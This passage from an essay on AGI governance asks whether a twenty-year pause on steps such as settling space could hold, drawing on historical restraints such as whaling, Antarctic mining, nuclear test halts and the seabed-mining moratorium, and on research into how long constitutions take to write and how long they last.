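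His premise is that only three things could stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong coordination among several powers, or a defensive advantage so great that a society can ignore its rivals. The chance of an evolutionary future is then at least the chance that none of them arises. Suppose, for illustration, a 60% chance of no world government, a 70% chance of no strong coordination if there is no world government, and an 80% chance of no defensive advantage if there is neither. Multiplying these gives about 34%.

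Only coordination helps much with the forecast. A world government would leave no independent governments to make an agreement, and a strong defence would protect a society that wanted to wait but wouldn't stop others from settling space. With the invented figures, the chance of strong coordination without a world government is 0.6 × 0.3, or 18%. This is a rough upper limit on the chance of a pause, because powers that can coordinate might not choose to pause. The chance could still be higher, since keeping an agreement for twenty years might take less coordination than ending harmful competition for good.

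In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it technically possible to build institutions that pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The goals of human institutions change because people die and their successors disagree with them. AGI systems needn't age, and they could store a detailed record of their goals in many places and use error correction to keep every copy exact. If one system's goals changed anyway, the others could restore it to an earlier version.

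This argument assumes that engineers can give AGI systems goals that they reliably pursue, and that the institution is strong enough to defeat any rival. Finnveden and his colleagues suppose that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself. The competition Assadi describes would prevent such an agreement, so the two arguments are compatible. Assadi cites Finnveden and his colleagues' work as a reason to think that humanity might still choose its future. But he doubts that AGI systems will coordinate easily, because neural networks may be as hard for them to read and modify as brains are for people.

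If AGI systems could reliably enforce a treaty, the risk of a breakout might fall almost to zero. If each of ten parties had a 0.01% chance of breaking out each year, a pause would have a 98% chance of lasting twenty years. But using AGI systems as enforcers would raise the same worries as treaty bots. A government that alone controlled such systems would also have less reason to join a pause, since it could use them to make its preferences permanent.

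## When have countries held back from something they could have done?

Rivals have agreed to hold back before, without AGI systems to enforce the agreements. Several of these restraints have lasted for decades, though most required the parties to give up little. When people paused to decide something, they usually either resumed within about three years or ended up with a ban.

### Scientists who stopped their own research

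In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared, for example, that someone might accidentally create bacteria that resisted antibiotics or carried genes from tumour viruses. Berg, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer were pioneers in the field, according to Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*, so they were putting off their own work too.

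About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California the following February. In under four days they agreed that most of the experiments could go ahead with precautions that matched the risk. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued rules along these lines for the researchers it funded. The strict halt lasted seven months, or nearly two years counting up to the NIH rules. The organisers had kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda, which made agreement easier. A deliberation pause, however, would be largely about questions of that kind.

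In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a sixty-day pause in experiments that could help bird flu spread between mammals, and the pause lasted a year. In October 2014, the US government stopped funding "gain-of-function" experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It halted about twenty projects, though it later let some resume. An advisory board reported in May 2016, and the NIH lifted the funding pause in December 2017, once it had a new review procedure. Researchers in other countries could have continued such experiments throughout the funding pause.

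President Trump ordered a new halt in 2025, and according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, a policy dated 20 July 2026 prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Borderline projects may still qualify for funding after an independent review. Huxiu's Chinese article *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that 40 projects halted in 2025 will stay on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the policy could turn out either too lax or too strict. A forecaster would now record this case as a prohibition, although in 2018 it would have counted as a pause that ended in permission.

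Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an embryo so that the resulting person can pass the change on. At a summit in Washington in December 2015, the organisers said it would be irresponsible to try this in patients until it was safe and society broadly agreed that it was appropriate. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to try to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

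In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists called in *Nature* for a more formal moratorium. Countries would allow no heritable genome editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years, while they discussed it. After that, any country could go ahead if it gave public notice and consulted others. This is one of the clearest designs for a deliberation pause on a single technology, but governments didn't adopt it, though many already had their own laws. A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos and none expressly allowed them. He Jiankui's experiment therefore didn't start a race, although it showed that a statement by scientists couldn't stop one determined person.

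### Mirror life

The most recent scientific halt concerns mirror bacteria, which nobody has made. Biological molecules have a handedness, like gloves. Natural proteins are made of left-handed building blocks and DNA of right-handed ones, but in mirror bacteria all these molecules would have the opposite handedness. Immune systems, antibiotics and the viruses that infect bacteria mostly work by fitting the shapes of natural molecules, so they might not stop mirror bacteria that escaped.

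Adamala and Glass write in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they began working towards a mirror cell in about 2018 and now think such research should stop. They were among 38 experts who published a warning in *Science* in December 2024. The group wanted work towards mirror organisms to stop unless "compelling evidence" emerged that the organisms would be safe, according to Chemistry World's *Pause work on ‘mirror life’, recommends panel of international experts*. In February 2025 nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a similar appeal at Asilomar. Some of the signatories write in Think Global Health's *Mirror life addressing potential biothreat* that, as far as they know, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria has stopped.

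The scientists gave up little by holding back. The 38 experts thought mirror bacteria were at least ten years away and offered limited benefits, since chemists can make useful mirror molecules by other means. Ting Zhu, a biochemist in Hangzhou who works on mirror-image molecules, told Chemistry World that he supported caution but didn't expect anyone to make a complete mirror bacterium in the foreseeable future. Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a strategic advantage and already existed when experts warned about them.

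Mint attributes the lasting halt to five conditions. No commercial money had gone into the research, the community was small, no state was competing to get there first, the pioneers were willing to drop their own work, and the field agreed that nobody could contain the harm. A pause after AGI might meet none of these conditions. Companies and governments would already have invested heavily, and many people would see settling space as an opportunity rather than a danger.

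Even with these advantages, governments have been slow to act. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium, but The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* quotes a biosecurity expert who is disappointed that major scientific bodies haven't imposed one. The new American policy bars federal funding for mirror life, though Huxiu notes that no government has yet outlawed the research. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises a RAND report that says some scientists may pursue it anyway and recommends working with China early. The halt is less than two years old, and The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* warns that progress in biology and AI is bringing mirror life closer.

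### Antarctica

Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty on 1 December 1959. They agreed to ban military bases and nuclear explosions on the continent. Seven of them claimed parts of it, and some of the claims overlapped. The treaty left every claim as it was, but nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can strengthen its own claim or weaken anyone else's. A country therefore loses no legal ground by waiting. Governments could include the same rule in a pause on settling space, where each would otherwise worry that a rival's research station was the start of a claim.

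The Antarctic Treaty didn't cover mining. In 1977 the parties urged everyone to hold off while they negotiated rules, and by 1988 they had drafted an agreement that would have permitted regulated mining. According to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection*, Australia and France then decided not to bring that agreement into force, and Australia pushed for full environmental protection instead. Governments adopted the *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1991) in Madrid on 4 October 1991. Holding back for fourteen years had given them time to change their minds and choose nearly the opposite of what they had drafted.

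The Antarctic mining ban has no time limit, as the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol* explains, although many people believe it expires in 2048. Until then, the countries with voting rights can change it only by unanimous agreement. They also can't lift the ban unless a binding set of mining rules is in force, according to the explanatory notes to Britain's *Antarctic Act 2013* (2013).

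All the voting countries, including Russia and China, reaffirmed the ban on Antarctic mining in Helsinki in 2023, according to Daily Maverick (2024). That January, campaigners in Cape Town had protested against the arrival of the *Karpinsky*, a Russian survey ship they suspected of looking for oil and gas. The ban exempts scientific research, and a seismic survey can serve science and prospecting equally well. But nobody has opened a mine or had much reason to, since most of the continent lies under thick ice and minerals are cheaper elsewhere.

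### Whaling

The ban on commercial whaling is the closest example of what a deliberation pause might look like after forty years. In July 1982 the International Whaling Commission (IWC) voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set commercial catch limits at zero from 1986 (EBSCO, *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect*). The California Coastal Commission's *Opposition to International Whaling Commission proposal* (2010) quotes the clause, which required the IWC to review the best scientific advice by 1990. According to the IWC's *The 'moratorium'*, the commission made the decision because scientists didn't know enough to set safe limits and governments disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all.

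Scientists spent more than eight years developing a cautious method for calculating catch limits, and the IWC accepted it. But members would not lift the ban without an inspection system. From 1994 they set up working groups on observers, costs, DNA records and compliance, and in 2006 they concluded that the talks were at an impasse. Governments that opposed all whaling had little reason to finish rules that would allow it to resume.

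The voting rule favoured those who wanted to keep the whaling moratorium, because the International Whaling Commission needs a three-quarters majority to change its catch limits. In 2005 Japan proposed an inspection system that would also have lifted the moratorium. The proposal got 23 of 52 votes and needed 39. A year later members declared by 33 votes to 32 that the moratorium was no longer necessary, but a simple majority couldn't end it. Another attempt failed in Hobart, Tasmania, on 2 October 2026, when Grenada withdrew a draft resolution from Antigua and Barbuda that would have opened a path back to commercial whaling (Kessler, 2026, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*).

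Hanson's fear that a pause might never end is realistic for the whaling ban, though countries that want to resume whaling can leave the IWC. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs complains in *Whaling in Japan* of more than thirty years of fruitless dialogue. Japan left the IWC on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next month. According to NOAA Fisheries' *International Whaling Commission*, Norway and Iceland hunt legally because Norway formally objected to the ban and Iceland has a reservation to it.

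The ban still seems to have worked fairly well. Statista's *Whaling no end in sight* puts the number of whales killed at 6,718 in 1986 and 1,213 in 2023, a fall of 82%. Some of that fall might have happened without the ban. Mongabay's *Global moratorium on whaling a defining moment turns 40* (2026) notes that commercial whaling was already declining by the 1970s because whalers had killed so many whales, and that some fleets had stopped before the ban.

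The whaling moratorium meets the full question's requirements for a named activity, a reason to wait, a standing body and a lawful way out. Judges would still have to answer "no" almost immediately, because Norwegian whalers killed 752 minke whales in 1986 and 1987.

### Waste, the Moon and the bomb

Several countries used to sink drums of radioactive waste in the ocean. In February 1983 the parties to the London Convention, a 1972 treaty on dumping at sea, voted for a voluntary halt while experts reviewed the risks. The experts didn't find that dumping was clearly worse than the alternatives, but in 1985 the parties extended the halt indefinitely and broadened the review to cover social, legal and economic questions. In November 1993 they voted for a ban, which took effect in February 1994.

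Earlier in 1993, a Russian government report revealed that the Soviet Union had secretly dumped reactors and other radioactive waste at sea for decades. A Russian ship dumped liquid waste in the Sea of Japan weeks before the vote to ban such dumping, and Russia didn't accept the ban until 2005. Most countries could stop easily because they could bury their waste on land. The parties must still review the science every 25 years, so some deliberation continues.

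The Moon Agreement of 1979 is the nearest precedent for holding back in space. Its parties treat the Moon's resources as the "common heritage of mankind" and promise to set up an international system for sharing them when mining is about to become feasible. American critics feared that this would amount to a moratorium on mining until everyone agreed. No country that has launched its own astronauts has ratified the agreement. Saudi Arabia withdrew in January 2024, leaving seventeen parties. Since 2015, American law has let companies own what they extract.

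By contrast, more than 110 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, have joined the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which forbids governments from claiming the Moon or any other part of space. Countries found it easier to renounce owning the Moon before anyone had landed there than to share specific resources afterwards. This supports MacAskill's advice to agree on space before anyone is clearly winning.

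Efforts to stop nuclear testing include both a collapse and a partial success. In November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing while they negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva. They had announced their pauses separately, with no written agreement or inspectors. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower said that the United States was free to resume but would give notice first. France, which had made no promise, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, after 34 months, and the United States followed within two weeks. Two months after resuming, the Soviet Union set off the largest bomb ever exploded.

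In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union settled for a treaty banning all nuclear tests except underground ones, which were the hardest to detect from abroad. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996. It has never entered into force, but the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China have not announced a nuclear explosion since. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017.

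The later halt was much easier for countries to accept than the first. By 1996 the nuclear powers had run about 2,000 tests and could use the data in computer simulations, and a worldwide network of sensors could detect most cheating. The halt could still end. Russia withdrew its ratification of the test ban treaty in 2023, and in October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered new tests, though his energy secretary said they would not involve nuclear explosions.

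### Rulers who turned away

Two older cases often come up in discussions of technological restraint, and historians doubt the popular version of each. The first is Japan's isolation, which began between 1633 and 1639, when the Tokugawa shoguns, its military rulers, forbade Japanese people to travel abroad and expelled the Portuguese. They wanted to keep out Christianity and stop regional lords from getting rich from foreign trade. The policy lasted until American warships arrived in 1853. But the historian Ronald Toby has shown that Japan never closed completely. It kept up diplomacy with Korea and traded with the Dutch and Chinese at Nagasaki.

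Noel Perrin's book *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) popularised the idea that Japan also renounced firearms after using them more than almost any other country. Later historians, including David Howell, found that guns remained common. Farmers used them to scare off wild boar, and the shoguns and lords kept their arsenals. Japanese gunmakers fell behind European ones mainly because the country fought few wars for two centuries. Japan's case looks more like a government controlling weapons in peacetime than a society deciding to give up a technology.

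China's Ming emperors sent seven large fleets into the Indian Ocean under the admiral Zheng He between 1405 and 1433, and then stopped. The voyages were expensive, and mostly followed known trade routes to display the emperor's power and collect tribute. The emperor who started them died in 1424, and later rulers needed money for the northern frontier. This history complicates the popular account that China could have dominated the world's oceans and chose to turn inward. Chinese merchants also continued to sail to South-East Asia, often illegally. The court had banned private overseas trade in 1371, before Zheng He's first voyage, and relaxed the ban in 1567.

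Neither government held back to give itself time to decide something. Both could hold back because no nearby rival could take advantage, and Japan's seclusion ended soon after a stronger rival appeared.

### Agreements that failed

The Baruch Plan is probably the closest historical match for the situation after AGI. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations an international authority that would control all dangerous nuclear work, from uranium mining onwards. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was running, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator.

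The Soviet Union wanted the United States to disarm first and refused to give up its veto. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the Baruch Plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not proceed without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Each side would have had to accept being weaker for a while and trust the other not to exploit it. An AI pause would require the same of the leading country and the one catching up.

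An attempt to ban human cloning failed even though hardly any government wanted cloned babies. France and Germany proposed a UN treaty against them in 2001. The United States, Costa Rica and others insisted that it also forbid cloning embryos for research, which Britain and several other countries allowed. In November 2003 a UN committee voted by 80 to 79 to postpone the question. In March 2005 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. A pause that covers space and one other step could fail in the same way if governments agree about space but disagree about, say, artificial minds.

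A country can sign a treaty and then break it. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no inspectors, and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

### Technologies that people left alone

Most of these cases involve a formal decision. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, has a list called *Incentivized technologies not pursued* that also includes technologies people neglected despite a large apparent incentive. The group has investigated three of them and names others as plausible cases, such as airships, nuclear explosions for construction and the genetic engineering of humans.

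The largest example is geoengineering, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the Earth. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that this could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for about a thousandth of the cost. Scientists and campaigners have prevented most of the experiments that would show whether it is safe, and opponents cite the lack of evidence as a reason not to experiment. Scientific opinion can shift quickly. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on the subject in 2006, the number of papers grew more than twentyfold in two years.

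In the second case, some countries, such as Italy, gave up nuclear power, and others regulated it so heavily that they built few plants. AI Impacts estimates the losses at up to tens of billions of dollars a year and thousands of lives, mostly from dirtier fuels. The third case is human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have made COVID-19 vaccines available more than a month sooner, but nobody tested a COVID-19 vaccine this way until several were already approved.

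AI Impacts itself doubts that these sums show people can resist enormous temptations, because it is often unclear who would have collected the money. A vaccine company that finished a month earlier wouldn't have earned the value of all the lives it saved. Regulators had even less reason to take the risk, since people blame them for approving something harmful and rarely for blocking something good. A government that took the solar system's resources could keep them, so it would be tempted much more directly.

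Restraint also slowed the development of the technologies. Countries that built few reactors learned little about building them cheaply, so they had less reason to build more. This effect would help sustain a deliberation pause only if countries also stopped developing the technology for the forbidden steps. If AI and robotics continued to improve on Earth, settling space would get easier every year of the pause.

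### What the lasting cases share

Countries have held back in large part when they had little to give up. Antarctic ore wasn't worth mining, whales were scarce, and the nuclear powers had already learned most of what they needed from tests. The Baruch Plan and the Moon Agreement would have required the strongest countries to give up something they valued highly, and they or their rivals refused. A pause after AGI would also require such a sacrifice, unless the parties first froze their claims, as in Antarctica, or guaranteed each other a share.

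The lasting treaties also stay in force unless a large majority changes them, whereas any of the three governments could end the 1958 test moratorium with an announcement, and one agency could lift the American funding pause. It also helped that outsiders could see a mine or a whaling fleet more easily than they could judge whether an experiment counted as gain-of-function.

Many of these restraints survived because breaches did limited damage. Norway's whalers didn't wipe out the minke whale, and North Korea's tests didn't lead the larger powers to resume theirs. Of the lasting treaties in the table, only the two on Antarctica seem to have gone twenty years without a clear breach. But a single breach could defeat a pause on settling space.

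The restraints that began as pauses lasted longest when people came to see the activity as wrong. Whaling, dumping waste at sea and Antarctic mining all went from study or negotiation to a ban that many governments now do not want to reconsider. The same attitude would help a pause for deliberation last, but it could also stop the deliberation. In none of the cases below did restraint last twenty years without a known breach while people kept the question open. The list probably makes restraint look more common than it is, because people remember treaties better than failed proposals.

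| Case | Step held back | Who agreed | What they gave up | How long it lasted | Meant for deliberation? | How it ended, or status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Certain gene-splicing experiments | Biologists worldwide | Months of research | 7 months (1974–75) | Yes, on safety | Work resumed; US rules followed in 1976 |
| Gain-of-function | Making certain viruses more dangerous | US government | About 20 projects at first | 3 years (2014–17) | Yes, on safety | Funding resumed; new halt in 2025, prohibition in 2026 |
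| Heritable genome editing | Pregnancies with edited embryos | Scientists; many national laws | Possible treatments | 3 years to first breach (2015–18) | Yes | He Jiankui broke it; most relevant national policies forbid it |
| Mirror life | Creating mirror bacteria | 38 experts, then nearly 100 signatories | Little | Under 2 years so far | Partly | Apparently holding |
| Antarctic Treaty | Military bases, new claims | 12 countries at first | Little | 65 years in force | No | In force |
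| Antarctic mining | Mining and drilling | Antarctic Treaty parties | Little so far | 14 years as a pause, then 35 since the Protocol | At first | Ban in force, with no end date |
| Whaling | Commercial hunting | IWC, by 25 votes to 7 | A shrinking industry | 40 years so far | Yes | In force; Japan, Norway and Iceland opted out |
| Radioactive dumping | Sinking waste at sea | London Convention parties | A cheap means of disposal | 11 years as a pause, then 32 as a ban | Yes | Ban in force |
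| Moon Agreement | Mining without shared rules | 17 current parties | Almost nothing | 42 years in force | Partly | Leading space powers stayed out |
| First nuclear test halt | All nuclear tests | US, Britain, Soviet Union | New weapon designs | 34 months (1958–61) | To negotiate | Soviet Union resumed testing |
| Later nuclear test halt | All nuclear tests | Most countries | Some confidence in weapons | 30 years among the five largest powers | No | Treaty not in force; three other countries have tested |
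| Tokugawa seclusion | Travel and most foreign contact | Japan's rulers | Trade and foreign technology | Over 200 years | No | American warships forced Japan to open |
| Ming voyages | State fleets to the Indian Ocean | China's rulers | Prestige and tribute | No later revival of the fleets | No | Private trade continued |
| Baruch Plan | National nuclear weapons | No agreement | Would have been the US monopoly | Never began | No | Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 |
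| UN cloning treaty | Human cloning | No binding agreement | Little for cloned babies, more for research | Never began | No | Non-binding declaration in 2005 |
| Biological weapons | Developing and stockpiling them | Parties to the 1972 convention | A weapon of uncertain use | 51 years in force | No | In force, despite secret Soviet violations |
| Geoengineering | Large-scale cooling of the Earth | No formal agreement | Up to trillions of dollars a year, widely spread | About 50 years since first proposals | No | Research has grown since 2006 |
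| Nuclear power | Building reactors | Some countries, such as Italy | Up to tens of billions of dollars a year | Decades | No | Varies by country |
| COVID-19 challenge trials | Infecting volunteers to test vaccines | Regulators and ethics boards | A month or more of vaccine use | Until several vaccines had approval | No | Researchers ran trials later |

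## How long have societies deliberated before a founding decision?

Governments have often held back from something without deciding much while they waited. A deliberation pause also needs people to keep working on the decision for at least twenty years, and societies rarely spend that long on even their most important choices.

### How long constitutions take and how long they last

Ginsburg, Elkins and Blount (2009), in *Does the Process of Constitution-Making Matter?*, found that the national constitutions they studied took an average of 16 months to make, with a median of 10. They drew a random sample of 150 from the 806 adopted between 1789 and 2005, and could date the start and end of the work for 148. They usually counted from the official announcement of a new constitution, or failing that from a later event such as the drafters' election or first meeting, until the constitution became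 official. Romania's government took 15 days over its 1938 constitution, and Myanmar's took 17 years over the constitution of 2008.

These figures imply that at most one of the 148 processes lasted twenty years, as long as a deliberation pause, which is a base rate below 1%. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 22 months, and two twenty-year processes alone would have raised it to at least 26 months. But the sample includes only completed constitutions, so it leaves out long efforts that failed or are still going on.

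Ginsburg and colleagues suspect that very fast and very slow processes happen mostly in countries that aren't democracies. The public has no time to organise during a fast process and stops paying attention to a slow one. In Myanmar's slow process, the generals chose the drafters and shut out the party that had won 80% of the seats in the last election. They governed throughout, so they lost little by the delay. A government that dominates the world after AGI could use a long deliberation in the same way.

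Deliberation may also take longer when nobody knows who will hold power afterwards. Aydin-Cakir proposes using the length of the process to measure that uncertainty in *Duration of the constitution-making process as an indicator of post-constitutional political uncertainty*, which compares Egypt with Tunisia. Egypt's drafters took about six months in 2012, and the army suspended their constitution the next year. Tunisia's drafters took 27 months, and their constitution lasted eight years. Two countries are weak evidence, but they suggest deliberation after AGI would last longer if power were still widely spread.

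Constitutions last much longer than they take to write. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, recorded 792 new constitutions between 1789 and 2006, of which 192 were still in force. Using survival analysis to account for those still in force, they estimated that about half of constitutions end by age 18 and about a fifth reach 50. Their later book puts life expectancy at 19 years, the lifespan Jefferson proposed (*Conclusion*, 2012). A constitution is therefore slightly less likely than not to last as long as the shortest deliberation pause.

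According to the 2007 paper, countries are most likely to replace a constitution when it is around ten or thirty-five years old. ICONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009) includes an extract from the book that gives a single peak at fifteen. If pauses behave similarly, surviving the first five years should add little to a forecaster's confidence that a pause will last.

Flexible constitutions last longer. In Elkins and colleagues' model, a constitution that is one standard deviation easier to amend than average has a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for one that is one standard deviation harder to amend. Ginsburg and Melton also attribute the survival of Norway's constitution, then 200 years old, to its flexibility, according to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014). A pause treaty might likewise last longer if the parties could adjust its exceptions.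 But a constitution counts as surviving in these data however much people amend it, whereas a pause ends if the parties remove the ban.

### What happened while people deliberated

| Case | Start | End | Result | What people held back from meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia convention | May 1787 | September 1787 | New US constitution | Nothing |
| Council of Trent | December 1545 | December 1563 | Catholic doctrine and reforms, but no reunion with Protestants | Religious change in Germany, briefly |
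| South Africa | February 1990 | December 1996 | Democratic constitution | The ANC's armed struggle |
| Third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea | December 1973 | December 1982 | Convention, in force since 1994 | Seabed mining |
| European convention and Lisbon Treaty | February 2002 | December 2009 | Lisbon Treaty, after voters rejected a constitution | Some votes on the constitution |
| Chile | November 2019 | December 2023 | Voters rejected two drafts | Nothing |

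The Philadelphia delegates finished in under four months. Congress had asked them only to revise the Articles of Confederation, the existing constitution, but they wrote a new one. While they were meeting, Congress passed the Northwest Ordinance, which set the terms for settling a territory larger than France. Existing governments could likewise begin dividing up space before a convention on its future had reported.

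The Council of Trent lasted eighteen years, though the bishops met at Trent for only a little over four. In 1548, Emperor Charles V tried to contain Germany's religious dispute until the council decided. He imposed the Augsburg Interim, which restored most Catholic practices but let Protestant clergy stay married. Rebellious princes forced him to abandon it in 1552. Three years later, the Peace of Augsburg let most princes choose between Lutheranism and Catholicism. This settled much of the dispute eight years before the council finished.

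South Africa's negotiators agreed in 1993 on an interim constitution and 34 principles that the final constitution had to follow. An elected assembly then had two years to write that constitution. The Constitutional Court rejected the first version in September 1996 and approved an amended one in December. The African National Congress (ANC) had suspended its armed struggle in August 1990, but about 14,000 people died in political violence between then and the 1994 election. The interim constitution also gave the larger parties seats in the cabinet for five years, so the old government could keep some power even if it lost the election.

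European Union leaders declared a "period of reflection" in June 2005, after French and Dutch voters rejected the proposed constitution, and extended it a year later. Britain and some other countries put off their own votes on the constitution, but the EU still admitted Romania and Bulgaria in January 2007. In June 2007, after two years of reflection, the leaders agreed to put most of the rejected text into what became the Lisbon Treaty.

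In Chile, 78% of voters supported writing a new constitution in 2020, but 62% rejected a left-wing draft in 2022 and 56% rejected a conservative one in 2023. President Boric then ruled out a third attempt during his term. The 1980 constitution stayed in force throughout, and Congress made it easier to amend. A country can therefore deliberate for four years and still keep a constitution that most voters wanted to replace.

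The law of the sea conference encouraged some countries to claim fishing zones before it reached an agreement. In 1976 and 1977, the United States, the Soviet Union and others claimed zones 200 nautical miles wide because they could see that the conference was likely to approve them.

### The seabed

Potato-sized nodules containing manganese, nickel, cobalt and copper lie on parts of the deep ocean floor. In 1969 the UN General Assembly called on everyone to refrain from mining the seabed beyond national waters until there was an international system to govern it. The vote was 62 to 28 with 28 abstentions, and the United States voted against. The resolution wasn't binding, but the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea forbids its parties to mine there without a contract from the International Seabed Authority, which began work in 1994.

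The Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026), but it still has no rules for commercial mining. Nobody has mined commercially in international waters, although companies have tested equipment there. It has been 57 years since the UN resolution and 32 since the convention came into force.

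This is the best precedent for a deliberation pause. It covers a specific step, involves many independent governments, and has a standing body working on the question. Unlike the whaling moratorium and the nuclear test halts, it has also lasted more than twenty years without a known breach while the decision stayed open. However, mines on land supplied the same metals more cheaply for most of that time, so companies gave up little. Governments were also mainly negotiating how to mine, with much less discussion of whether anyone should.

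The United States never joined the convention, and since 2025 it has been preparing to license mining on its own. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) describes the steps so far. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for national and international waters. In January 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) let companies apply for exploration and mining rights at the same time. The American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied the next day for rights to 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific. Three other companies have applied for exploration licences.

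NOAA found in May that the application met the legal requirements. The agency still had to publish a draft environmental impact statement, take public comments and issue a final version before deciding, according to the Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*. The Metals Company (TMC) first expected a decision by the end of March 2027. On 9 November 2026 it said it expected one by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Its shares rose 13% that morning, so it has a reason to sound optimistic. Even with a permit, it could face lawsuits in the United States and elsewhere before mining anything.

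The Authority's members have not agreed on a response. In March 2026 its council approved no mining and left liability and profit-sharing unresolved, according to A&O Shearman's *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026). The council also considered an inquiry into whether subsidiaries of The Metals Company had broken their contracts by supporting the American route. In July it nevertheless extended one subsidiary's exploration contract, according to Ekolist.cz's *Greenpeace*. The annual session then ended without mining rules, though members gave mining companies provisional observer status, blue News' *Deep-sea mining* (2026) reports.

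More than 45 countries now want a moratorium on deep-sea mining until scientists understand its environmental effects, and by November some governments were seeking a ban, according to MiningMX's *Deep-sea mining sparks fierce global debate ahead of COP31* (2026). The wait could therefore end with a ban for most countries and one country mining anyway. *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (Tomassoni, 2026) reports that the United States also awarded its first seabed exploration leases that month, after a company bid $6 million for 31.5 million acres, or about 19 cents an acre. These leases are in American waters, so they don't break the international wait.

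If NOAA grants the permit in December, a restraint that lasted decades will have nearly collapsed within about twenty months of a president's order. Permitted exploration contributed to this, since parts of the area in the American application overlap with areas that the company's subsidiaries explored under contracts from the Authority. The Antarctic Treaty avoids this problem by freezing claims. Under a pause on settling space, research probes could likewise lead to companies with surveys to sell and investors to repay.

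### Clauses that postpone a decision

Sometimes negotiators agree to postpone a question until a fixed date. At Philadelphia, delegates from South Carolina and Georgia would not accept a constitution that let Congress end the import of enslaved people. The compromise barred Congress from doing so before 1808, and another clause forbade amending this protection before then. Until 1808, Congress could only tax the trade, at up to ten dollars a person. James Madison objected that twenty more years of the trade would do all the harm anyone feared from it.

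Congress banned the trade as soon as it could. President Jefferson asked for a ban in December 1806, Congress passed one the following March, and it took effect on 1 January 1808. But the clause had protected the trade for twenty years instead of suspending it. South Carolina reopened its ports to the trade at the end of 1803, and ships brought about 40,000 enslaved Africans to Charleston in the four years before the ban. The ban also did not end slavery. The number of people enslaved in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly four million in 1860, and slavery ended only through a civil war.

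If the parties to a pause likewise agreed only to discuss space in twenty years, anyone able to settle it would have a strong incentive to do so before then.

A fixed date works best when something happens automatically on that date. The Lisbon Treaty postponed new voting rules until November 2014, and they took effect on time. An American law of 1980 banned commercial seabed mining before 1988. Legal 500 says the law was meant as a stopgap until countries agreed on the Law of the Sea convention. Nobody mined when the ban ended, because it wasn't profitable.

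Deadlines for reaching agreement are easier to miss. In 2021 Nauru, which sponsors one of The Metals Company's subsidiaries, used a clause that required the Seabed Authority to finish its mining rules within two years. The Authority had not finished them by July 2023. Sometimes the whole agreement is replaced before the deadline. Bolivia's 1828 constitution forbade any amendment until 1838, but Bolivia replaced it in 1831.

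### Questions that stayed open for decades

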